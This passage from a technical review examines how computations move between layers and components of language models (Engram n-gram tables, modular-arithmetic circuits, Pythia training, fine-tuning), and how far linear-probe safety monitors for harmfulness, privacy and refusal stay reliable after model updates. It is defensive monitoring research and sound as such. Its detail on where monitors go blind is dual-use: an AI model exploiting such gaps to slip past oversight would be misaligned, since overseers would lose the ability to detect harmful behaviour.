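The tables are more likely to affect a monitor for the names of chemicals or people than one that judges the intent behind a long conversation. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the tables after training, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. The model had never trained without its tables, so these results probably exaggerate how much it depends on them, but the difference between the two kinds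 of task is large.

A developer could also train a probe on the retrieved rows, but it would be little better than a list of banned phrases, because the same three tokens always produce the same rows before the gate acts.

In both Engram-27B and MoE-27B, the residual stream has four parallel branches at each position instead of a single vector, which further complicates where to place a probe. Learned weights control how information flows between the branches, and Engram computes a separate gate for each one. A developer has to decide which branch a probe should read, or join all four.

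### Later models with n-gram tables

Engram has since moved from research into a large public model. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists 196 billion parameters in the model's Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar table, and *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. DeepSeek's model has 40 layers, with tables at layers 2 and 15 that cover up to four tokens. Qwen's has a single table at layer 2 that covers up to three tokens.

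DeepSeek's model relies heavily on its tables. Setting them to zero reduced its accuracy from 52.4% to 15.6% on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things. The answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much the gates vary. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate in one branch at layer 2 was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The same phrase can get very different gates in different contexts. At layer 15, the sum of the squared gates for "a good" was 57 times as high in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". The table's contribution scales with the square root of that sum, so it was about 7.5 times as large. For a typical phrase, the contribution at that layer was about twice as large in a high-gate context as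 in a low-gate one.

This affects the choice of a monitor's threshold. If toy model E added its flag u at anywhere from 0.13 to 1 times its full size, the AUROC would still be 1.0, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would miss some harmful phrases.

DeepSeek's model also limits where a probe can read. Its first 20 layers form an encoder and its last 20 form a decoder. To save computation, most prompt tokens don't go through the full decoder. A probe that pools over the whole prompt would have to read one of the first 20 layers, unless the developer ran the full decoder on those tokens too.

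Developers don't agree on the best depth for a lookup table. In *FactorEngram*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a variant in models with 340 million and 1 billion parameters. They put it at layers 10 and 12 by default because the middle layers worked well. They also list several other models with various kinds of lookup tables, including Google's Gemma 3n and LongCat-Flash-Lite. Knowing that a new model has a table is therefore not enough to predict which layer receives the table's information.

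A developer can add a lookup to a trained model without changing its weights. Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *NGM*, did this with six Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. They averaged the existing embeddings of the last few tokens and added the result to the residual stream at selected layers, scaled by how similar it already was to the stream. The addition would change the activations that a probe reads at those layers and later ones, so a developer can't assume that a monitor still works just because the weights are the same.

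### Clock and pizza

Tracing a computation through a model with billions of parameters is hard. Researchers have had more success with tiny transformers trained on one task, such as modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) examines a one-layer transformer that learned to add modulo 113. The paper led to an influential account in which attention multiplies the inputs.

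In this account, the embedding of a number a is a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a fixed angle. On a 12-hour clock w could be 30°, which puts 10 at 300° and 3 at 90°. The model adds the angles with the usual identities:

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(wa + wb) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Each term multiplies a number that depends on a by a number that depends on b. Attention can do this the same way the head in toy model T does.

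Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this the clock algorithm and asked what happens when attention can't multiply. They trained one transformer with ordinary attention and one with fixed, equal attention weights to add modulo 59. Both learned the task. The fixed-attention model could only average the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint between two points on the circle:

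midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. For 10 and 3 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. For 4 and 9, which also add up to 1, the midpoint is (−0.25, −0.07), at 195°. Doubling that gives 390°, which is 30° again. Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm, because the lines divide the circle into slices.

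Here the MLP has to double the angle, and *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how it does so. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints at a particular angle, and its output points in the direction of twice that angle. The sum of their outputs approximates an integral proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. The researchers confirmed this in another 150 transformers.

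The pizza algorithm's weakness is that numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 12 and 6, have their midpoint at the centre, where there is no angle to double. The network makes up for this by using several circles with different values of w. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the fixed-attention model, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

They had two main reasons for thinking that the models used different algorithms. After they isolated a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention model's outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula. They also measured how the output responded to small changes in each embedding. If a model multiplies x by y, the effect of changing x depends on y and vice versa, so the two effects generally differ. Their average cosine similarity was 0.99 in the fixed-attention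 model and 0.33 in the ordinary one.

The difference would matter to a probe that reads the stream between the attention step and the MLP. Take the 12-hour clock with a single circle, and suppose the probe has to detect whether the answer is between 1 and 5:

| Where the probe reads | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| After attention, before the MLP | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Output of the MLP | not needed | 0.99 |

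In the clock algorithm, attention has already produced the point for the answer, and its second coordinate is positive exactly when the answer is between 1 and 5. In the pizza algorithm, every pair of numbers has a partner with the same sum and the opposite midpoint, such as (10, 3) and (4, 9). Any linear probe's scores are therefore spread symmetrically around the same value for both classes, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. After the MLP, a linear probe can tell the classes apart for all but the opposite pairs.

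### Are the two algorithms really different?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the clock account in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They analysed hundreds of these circuits and downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained models. They looked at the inputs to the MLP neurons, where the two algorithms should differ most.

In both kinds of model, the input to each neuron was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no product of the two. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation among neurons that shared a frequency, and the points formed the filled disc of the pizza algorithm rather than the circle that the clock algorithm would have produced. The researchers proved that this circle can't arise when neurons have this form and their phases meet certain symmetry conditions. Trained networks almost always met these conditions, so the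 researchers concluded that the clock algorithm does not occur naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which shares several authors with this study, had already argued that MLPs and transformers learn one common algorithm.

This evidence is more direct than the original argument from outputs. Yip and colleagues give another reason to be careful with outputs. Models that use the pizza algorithm can have outputs closer to the clock formula because they add a second circle at twice the frequency to handle opposite pairs. The two models in Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' result still differ, though, and the gap between 0.99 and 0.33 suggests that ordinary attention contributes something that fixed attention does not.

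If they are right, the nonlinear step happens mainly in the MLP in both models, and a linear probe placed before the MLP would do badly in both. Clock and pizza would then no longer be a clear example of the same computation sitting in different components.

### Logarithms in the embedding table

Multiplication gives a better example of work done by an embedding table. Discrete logarithms turn multiplication modulo a prime number into addition. For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so the discrete logarithm of 2 is 2 and that of 6 is 3. Adding these logarithms gives 5, and 3⁵ = 5 (mod 7). This is the correct product, because 2 × 6 = 12 = 5 (mod 7).

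Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113 and found that its embedding table already held the numbers' discrete logarithms. Earlier researchers had looked for waves in the embeddings with the numbers in their ordinary order and found no clear pattern. When Nguyen sorted the numbers by their discrete logarithms, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 MLP neurons each responded mainly to one frequency. None did in the ordinary order. About 80% of training runs with different random seeds gave this result, and it also held for ten primes.

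In Nguyen's account, the embedding table converts each number to its logarithm, attention brings the two logarithms together at the equals sign, and the MLP does most of the addition. The embedding table is indexed by single tokens, so it can transform each number separately but can't store the product, which depends on two tokens. An n-gram table could store the product, with one row for each of the 12,544 pairs, and would leave attention and the MLP with almost nothing to do.

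Attention isn't necessary for modular multiplication either. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) describes a network that has only two layers of weights and receives both numbers at once. Its first weight matrix holds waves in the discrete logarithms, like Nguyen's embedding table, and adds the two numbers' contributions. The network then squares the sum, which also multiplies the contributions together, since (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y². The researchers first worked out these weights by hand and then found similar ones in networks trained to multiply modulo 97. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that both MLPs and transformers learn modular multiplication, although transformers took 1.42 times as long to generalise after fitting their training examples.

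Attention may do more when the modulus isn't prime. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan et al., 2026) studies a transformer that multiplies modulo 165. Its embeddings group numbers by the largest factor they share with 165, and the weights of one attention head follow the same groups, so the head may be sorting inputs by type before the MLP combines them. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not change any component to see whether the answers changed.

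### An alternative that the model doesn't use

A model may also leave a computation where it was even when another component could take it over. Fesser and colleagues showed this with a two-layer transformer that had to pick one of its input vectors and add a rotated copy of it to every position. An ordinary transformer does this by having every position attend to the chosen vector's position.

Fesser and colleagues then added a global pathway, which takes a weighted average over all positions and adds it to each one. The pathway could do the whole job without attention, but after training, attention still did it. In the second layer, the most-attended position received 0.91 of the attention, the same as without the pathway.

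The computation moved only when the researchers added a training penalty on any part of the attention output that was the same at every position. The 0.91 figure fell to 0.06, while the task error hardly changed (0.144 compared with 0.140). Switching off attention now had little effect, and switching off the pathway removed the shared vector.

The near-identical errors suggest that the pathway went unused because attention could already solve the task just as well, so training put no pressure on the model to switch. Engram-27B, by contrast, had 17 fewer experts per layer than the baseline, and its tables could store, with little computation, facts that the experts would otherwise have had to hold. The researchers also trained the tables at five times the usual learning rate. Any of these differences could have led the model to use the tables. A developer who knows only that a new model has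 an n-gram table can't tell whether the computation behind a particular monitor has moved into it.

Adding a component can also shift a computation other than the one the designer had in mind. In a larger vision transformer, Fesser and colleagues added gates that let attention heads switch off their output. Before this, idle heads had put their attention on certain tokens, which appeared 0.25 times per image. The gates eliminated these tokens, but tokens that sent a shared vector to the other positions rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. Adding the global pathway and its penalty brought that number down to 0.53.

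## How computations move during training and fine-tuning

A computation can also move within one model as training continues. Researchers often study this in Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 published checkpoints (saved snapshots) from each training run. They number layers and heads from 0, so layer 15 is the last of the 16 layers in Pythia-1b.

### The same algorithm in different heads

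*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a particular task. One task was to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others then pass this information on, and a final group copies "Mary" or makes "John" less likely.

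These steps remained about equally important once the circuit had formed, but the heads carrying them out changed. In Pythia-160m, head 6 of layer 4 began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion. Another task, naming a year later than a given one, relies on heads that find the next item in a sequence. Head 9 of layer 5 was the main such head until late in training, when it lost this behaviour just as head 0 of layer 11, the last layer, showed more of it.

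Tigges and colleagues concluded that researchers can often learn about other checkpoints by analyzing one. That is less reassuring for a developer using a probe, because a probe reads from a particular place in the model. A probe after layer 8 that depended on the layer-5 head's output could lose its signal once layer 11 had taken over the computation.

### Turnover among induction heads

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, measured this turnover for induction heads. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head attends from the second "A" to "B" and makes the model more likely to predict "B" next. Xu gave three models 2,000 sequences of random tokens with this pattern, and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to "B" at least 50 times as much as it would if its attention were spread evenly.

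Xu then compared the heads that passed this test when the circuit first appeared (F) with those that passed at the end of training (E), using the Jaccard similarity:

J = |F ∩ E| / |F ∪ E|

This is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have no heads in common.

| Model | Jaccard similarity | Stayed | Dropped out | Joined |
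|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| OLMo 1B | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 2/7 = 0.29 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Only about a third of the heads were in both sets, but the same overlap can result from quite different changes. OLMo gained heads and lost none, so its circuit grew rather than moved. In OLMoE, the ratios of the two strongest early heads, in layers 6 and 7, fell from above 150 to 1 and 3, while the ratio of a head in layer 9 rose from 25 to 165. A probe after layer 7 would miss whatever the layer-9 head contributes.

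A head that fails the test may still contribute to the model's prediction. Xu checked this by setting heads' outputs to zero and measuring how often the model still predicted "B". Removing the three Pythia heads that later failed the test lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed but didn't lower it at the end of training, so those heads had left the circuit. By then they attended mostly to the first token.

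But removing OLMoE's former induction head in layer 6 still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points at the end of training, a large drop for a model that was only about 5% accurate on this artificial task. The head had switched to attending from the second "A" to the first, which is an earlier step of the same computation. The Jaccard similarity is calculated as if the head had left the circuit, although only its role in the circuit had changed.

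### When subject–verb agreement changed layers

The clearest case of a computation changing layers comes from *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), a study of sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are". The model predicts the verb at "cabinet", so it has to carry the subject's number (singular or plural) there from "key" or "keys".

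Pythia-1b learned to do this early and stayed accurate, scoring 99.0% at training step 2,000 and 94.8% at the final step, 143,000. At first, heads 7 and 2 of layer 15 carried almost all of the information. By step 18,000, head 7 of layer 13 had become the most important and remained so until the end of training. Head 2 of layer 15 continued as a weaker channel.

To measure a head's importance, the researchers used the agreement gap G, the average log probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. They replaced the head's output either with its average over many sentences or with its output on the matching sentence whose subject had the other number (a form of activation patching):

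necessity = (G − G_average) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_other)

G_other is the gap when the model reads the other sentence but the researchers still score the original verb as correct. In the final model, G was 3.48 and G_other was −3.48. Averaging the output of the layer-13 head reduced the gap to 1.15, and swapping the output changed it to −1.25. The head's necessity was therefore 67% and its sufficiency 68%.

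For a probe on "cabinet", the shift determines at which layers the signal from the main heads has arrived:

| Where the probe reads | Step 2,000 | Step 18,000 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Stream after layer 12 | not yet | not yet |
| Stream after layer 13 or 14 | not yet | arrived |
| Stream after layer 15 | arrived | arrived |

A developer who tested a probe after layer 14 at step 2,000 might conclude that the model doesn't bring the subject's number to this position. After the shift, a probe at the same layer would probably work well. A linear probe should be enough, because nearly all of the head's effect passed through a single direction in its output.

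This is an inference, since Yao and colleagues did not train a monitor. A probe after layer 14 might also have done better than chance at step 2,000, because information can be readable before the model has learned to use it. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), a linear probe on layer 2 of Pythia-1b explained 86% of the variation in bracket nesting depth before the model was trained.

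The signal now arrives earlier, as it does in the change from MoE-27B to Engram-27B, which is safer for a monitor. In Pythia-160m, the computation for the later-year task moved later, from layer 5 to layer 11, which is riskier.

The change would have affected a probe on the subject itself less. Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest group of top-ranked MLP neurons at that position with at least 50% necessity and sufficiency. At step 18,000 the group had 21 neurons, and 18 of them were still in it at the end of training, although a different head now carried their information onward. For a property that belongs to one word, such as whether it names a dangerous chemical, the word's own position may therefore be a more stable place to probe than the position where the model later uses the information.

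The researchers also examined ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410m, trained from different random starting points. None had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. This is weaker evidence of relocation, because a single head often accounted for most of the computation and a change in which head ranks third may hardly matter.

### Movement between heads of one layer

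A circuit can change in some ways without affecting where a monitor reads. Ji and colleagues identified a circuit in Pythia-1b that completes sequences of nested brackets. Heads 2, 4 and 5 of layer 7 are among those that read which type of bracket has to close next.

Suppose further training moved this computation from head 2 to head 4. A probe on the output of head 2 would fail, but a probe on the residual stream after layer 7 would at most need refitting, because the stream includes both heads' outputs. Counting changed heads would not distinguish this move from the one from layer 15 to layer 13, although only the second changes which layers a monitor can use.

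### Circuit Distance and Circuit Stability

Most updates to a deployed model involve fine-tuning, which is much shorter than pretraining. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits while they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They used 15 datasets, and in their main runs they trained the models on one of five target tasks while trying to preserve performance on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. They treated individual weight matrices, such as the query matrix of an attention head, as components and the connections between them as edges.

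The causal effect of an edge, I(e), is how much the model's output changes when the researchers replace what passes along that edge. Circuit Distance adds up the changes in these effects:

CD = Σ |I(e) after training − I(e) before training|

The sum runs over all edges, and the researchers scale it so that they can compare tasks.

Circuit Stability measures how consistent the circuit is across examples. The researchers take two random samples, s and s′, each with 20% of the task's data, and rank the edges by causal effect in each:

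CS = average of ρ(ranking from s, ranking from s′)

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both samples put the edges in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Chen and colleagues interpret the four combinations as follows:

| | High stability | Low stability |
|---|---|---|
| **Large distance** | An established mechanism has moved to other components | The mechanism is moving and still changing |
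| **Small distance** | The mechanism is established and has stayed in place | The same components are still refining the mechanism |

Attention moved more than the MLPs throughout fine-tuning. The researchers also compared two tasks that rely mostly on attention with two that rely more on facts stored in MLPs. These are the results for Mistral-7B, with distances in units of 10⁻⁵:

| Task | CD, attention | CD, MLP | CS, attention | CS, MLP |
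|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reverse (reversing a list) | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| FEVER (factual statements) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| zsRE (factual statements) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The distance for attention was two to three times that for MLPs in all four tasks. Circuits also changed when there was little left to learn. On one task, continuing sentences like "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with the right pronoun, Mistral-7B was more than 85% accurate before fine-tuning. This high starting accuracy reduced the movement, but many of the important components still changed.

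Circuit Distance is an imperfect measure of relocation because it can be larger when effects only grow than when they move. If a circuit has two edges with effects of 0.2 and 0.1, the unscaled distance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 when they swap values, but 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 when both effects double and nothing moves. The formula also adds up the changes across edges without dividing by the number of edges. Each attention head has four matrices and each MLP only two, so attention could have the larger total partly because it has more edges.

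A further experiment suggests that some of the movement was real. Chen and colleagues found the 800 components that mattered most for arithmetic before fine-tuning and trained only those. This worked no better than training 800 random components. When they instead chose the components from the circuit that ordinary fine-tuning had produced, the model did better on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA. If the two circuits had differed only through measurement error, choosing from the later one should not have improved the results.

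The study tested no probes, and Circuit Distance doesn't distinguish movement within a layer from movement between layers, so the results are compatible with Duan's finding that refitting probes at the same layer usually recovers almost all of the lost AUROC. Still, they give a developer some reason to recheck the choice of layer sooner for a monitor that depends on combining information across a conversation, which attention does, than for one that depends on stored facts.

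### A circuit that stayed in place

Further training does not always change a circuit. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) examined a 124-million-parameter model trained first on FineWeb, a collection of web text, and then on OpenWebText, a similar collection. The same five heads, four in layer 8 and one in layer 7, passed the test for induction heads at the end of both phases (Jaccard similarity 1.00), and none lost much selectivity in between.

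The conditions favoured stability because both collections are English web text, the model was already well trained when the data changed, and the second phase covered only about 0.5 billion tokens. The three models with high turnover trained on hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens after their induction heads had formed. A short update on similar data may therefore leave a circuit unchanged, but we can't infer much from this result about longer updates, or about updates on computer code or another language.

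Training a new model from scratch is riskier for a monitor, even with the same architecture and data. In the same paper, Xu trained an eight-layer model six times from different random starting points. The leading heads for recalling a code word from earlier in the text differed from run to run.

In one run, accuracy depended almost entirely on four heads in the first layer. Removing them reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing all 32 heads in the last two layers left it at 83%. In another run, removing four heads from the last two layers reduced accuracy from 53% to 27%. An early layer chosen for a probe on the first model may therefore not suit the second.

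### How measurement error can look like movement

Researchers have to estimate circuits, and two estimates can differ even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a circuit has ten components, and each search returns eight of them at random plus two wrong ones. Two searches of the same model will share about 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4 of the right components. If the wrong ones don't overlap, the Jaccard similarity between the two results will be about 6.4 / (20 − 6.4) = 0.47.

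*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding or replacing a few equivalent examples can change the circuit that a method finds. It cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits found by EAP-IG, a widely used method. Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG at each checkpoint, so some of the fluctuation in their circuits could come from the circuit search.

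Cut-offs can exaggerate movement too, especially in small circuits. One of the three heads that dropped out of Pythia's induction circuit had a final ratio close to the cut-off of 50. If it had passed, the Jaccard similarity would have been 3/6 = 0.50 instead of 0.33. When Xu varied the cut-off between 30 and 100, the similarity in the three models ranged from 0.2 to 0.5. Turnover was substantial at every setting, but "about a third" is a rough figure.

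Chance attention patterns are a smaller concern here. Xu repeated the test on Pythia 1B with random target positions instead of "B", and 99% of the resulting ratios were below about 2 at each of five checkpoints. A head whose ratio falls from 156 to 1 has clearly changed its behaviour, whatever cut-off is used.

Circuit Distance has no cut-off, but it accumulates error. If an edge's effect hasn't changed and each measurement of it has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the expected absolute difference between two measurements is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. Because absolute differences are never negative, these errors add up over thousands of edges instead of cancelling. Attention had lower Circuit Stability than the MLPs, which suggests its measurements were noisier, so error may also explain part of its greater distance. Computing the distance between two samples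 of examples on the same, unchanged model would show how much distance to expect from error alone.

Redundancy can also make a computation harder to track. If several heads can do the same job, a test that removes one at a time may miss them all or identify a different one at each checkpoint. Ji and colleagues found that removing all eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1b together did far more damage than the total from removing each one separately.

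Anani and colleagues offer a way to filter out unstable results. They run the search many times, each time deleting every example with probability p. A component counts as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and as outside it if it is absent from more than a share τ. For the rest, the method gives no verdict. With high confidence, the verdicts then stay the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

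r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, r is 4. On language tasks in GPT-2 Small, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

The guarantee covers changes to the examples but not changes to the model. To compare two versions of a model, a developer could run the procedure on both and count a component as moved only if it is clearly inside one circuit and clearly outside the other. By a similar standard, the shift in subject–verb agreement is more convincing than most counts of attention heads, because the layer-13 head went from a negligible share of the effect to about two-thirds of it and remained the largest contributor at every later checkpoint the researchers examined.

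## How often unchanged monitors fail after a model update, and what repairs them

Tracing circuits after every update takes a lot of work, but a developer can check a monitor more directly by running the old probe on the new model. Duan did this for four monitors on two models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The harmfulness monitor detects harmful prompts, and the privacy monitor detects personal information. The high-stakes monitor separates high-stakes from low-stakes versions of synthetic prompts on the same topics. The refusal monitor uses XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and similar-sounding safe ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

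Each monitor was a linear probe on the last token of the prompt. Duan trained five probes after each of layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. The five probes at a given layer were trained on different random samples of the training data. All the probes then stayed frozen while the models went through 12 updates.

Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. The other seven used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains a small correction to each, called an adapter, which is the product of two thin matrices. At rank 16, which Duan used, the correction to a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix has about 115,000 trainable numbers instead of 12.8 million. Each model got one adapter for following instructions, one for safety and one for removing personal information.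 Duan tested each adapter both separately and merged into the weights, which gave six updates. The seventh was QLoRA, a safety adapter on top of a 4-bit model.

A cell is one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe. The full design would have 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, but three kinds of quantised model existed only for Qwen, which leaves 2,520. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update. Duan defined a big drop as a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and an operational failure as an AUROC below 0.70 after the update.

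| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, 8-bit or 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

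The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning doesn't depend on the exact cut-off for a big drop. With any cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07, the rate of big drops stayed below 7% for quantisation overall and above 35% for each kind of fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning percentages are less precise than they look, because the 720 cells in each LoRA row come from only six fine-tuned models. The two rows also amount to one test, since merging an adapter gives the same model apart from rounding. When Duan trained the safety adapter from three random starting points, the median change in AUROC varied by up to 0.024, which is large compared with the median drop of 0.037.

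### Privacy probes failed most often

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates include the quantised models, which made up a third of all cells but had only 16 of the 768 big drops. After fine-tuning alone, at least 82% of privacy probes had a big drop, compared with at most 12% of refusal probes.

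Part of the difference comes from the probes' starting AUROC. AUROC changes slowly near 1, so the same damage lowers it less in a probe that was nearly perfect. With normally distributed scores, losing 20% of the gap between the average positive and negative scores would lower an AUROC of 0.848 to about 0.795, but an AUROC of 0.993 only to about 0.975. But the privacy probes also lost more of that gap. Their median change corresponds to a loss of about 30%, compared with about 8% for the refusal probes.

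Duan suggests two possible reasons for the privacy probes' losses: personal information is a narrow, surface-level property that fine-tuning easily displaces, and two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the models on text containing such information. The second reason can't fully explain the losses, because in a later test the privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under safety training as well as privacy training.

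AUROC also understates some of the damage. The high-stakes probes lost only 0.014 in AUROC, but their recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points, more than for any other monitor. This recall figure is noisy because the test sets had at most about 150 negative examples. A 1% rate therefore allows only one false alarm, and the recall depends on one or two prompts.

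None of the six layers tested protected probes from every kind of update. Quantisation had little effect at any layer, but LoRA lowered AUROC at most of them, and QLoRA did the most damage in the middle of the network. Probes that read the model's response did worse than probes that read the prompt, losing 0.082 AUROC compared with 0.030 in a check on 12 cells.

### Most of the loss was drift

Duan refitted probes at the same layer in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so drift accounted for almost all of the typical loss.

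The 43–54% in the first table is therefore the rate at which frozen probes deteriorated. It doesn't measure how often monitors fail because a computation has moved to another layer. Since 98.1% is the median recovery, up to half of the 42 cells could have recovered less than that, and a few could have recovered much less.

Neither Duan nor the other studies of frozen probes described below measured how often relocation makes a monitor miss things. Measuring this directly would require refitting probes at every layer of both models, for many monitors and updates, and counting how often a probe at the old layer performs much worse than one at the best layer. These studies also kept the architecture the same in each update, so they provide no evidence about changes such as adding an n-gram table, where relocation seems more likely.

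### Larger updates that did less damage

Other researchers tested unchanged probes on much larger updates and found smaller changes in AUROC. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* covers four base models and two successors of each: a chat model from the same developer and a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples. The AUROC of the base-model probes moved by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a second set of prompts.

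This happened even though the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. If noise is equal in every direction, as in the earlier toy example, the share of the separation that a probe keeps equals the cosine of the angle. For the reasoning models, that share would be 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Some of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

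The frozen probes still scored below refitted ones in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033 AUROC. With the Llama-3.1-8B reasoning model, the frozen probe's AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.897, while a refitted probe reached 0.930. A developer who compared the frozen probe only with its past score would see a drop of 0.011 and miss most of the 0.033 gain from refitting.

Shire and Kim found even smaller changes in AUROC, and none of their 18 main tests on public model updates met Duan's criteria for a big drop or an operational failure. Surprisingly, small adapters damaged monitors more than full rounds of post-training did.

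The choice of monitor explains some of the difference between Duan's results and those of Shire and Kim. The results agree on XSTest, where Duan's refusal probes lost a median of only 0.005. But they differ a lot for harmfulness probes on WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and benign prompts that both studies used. The choice of layer doesn't explain the gap on WildGuardMix. Duan counted all six layers and Shire and Kim's main tests used only the best one, but when Shire and Kim tested every second layer for the first group of updates, only 2 of 156 cells met the criteria.

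A more likely reason is which tokens the probes read. Duan's probes read only the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim averaged over all tokens and the study of reasoning models averaged over the last eight. A chat model begins its answer from the last token, so training that changes the answers may change the activations there most. Laubrock's experiments fit this, since the effects of training appeared at positions after the text, not within it. Duan's adapters may also have changed the models more. Either way, 43% isn't a general failure rate for monitors after fine-tuning.

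### How much probe scores vary without an update

Some change in a probe's score is unavoidable. GPUs round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can depend on the batch size (how many prompts are processed at once), so the same model can produce slightly different activations for the same text. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured this effect with 768 probes for spam and film-review sentiment, varying the batch size and number format on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

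For probes on the last prompt token, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed. AUROC changed by at most 0.0005 on average at any token position. A drop that Duan counts as big is a hundred times as large, so rounding can't explain the failures after fine-tuning. Even the median change after quantisation, −0.002 to −0.006, is several times the rounding noise, but is too small to matter for most monitors.

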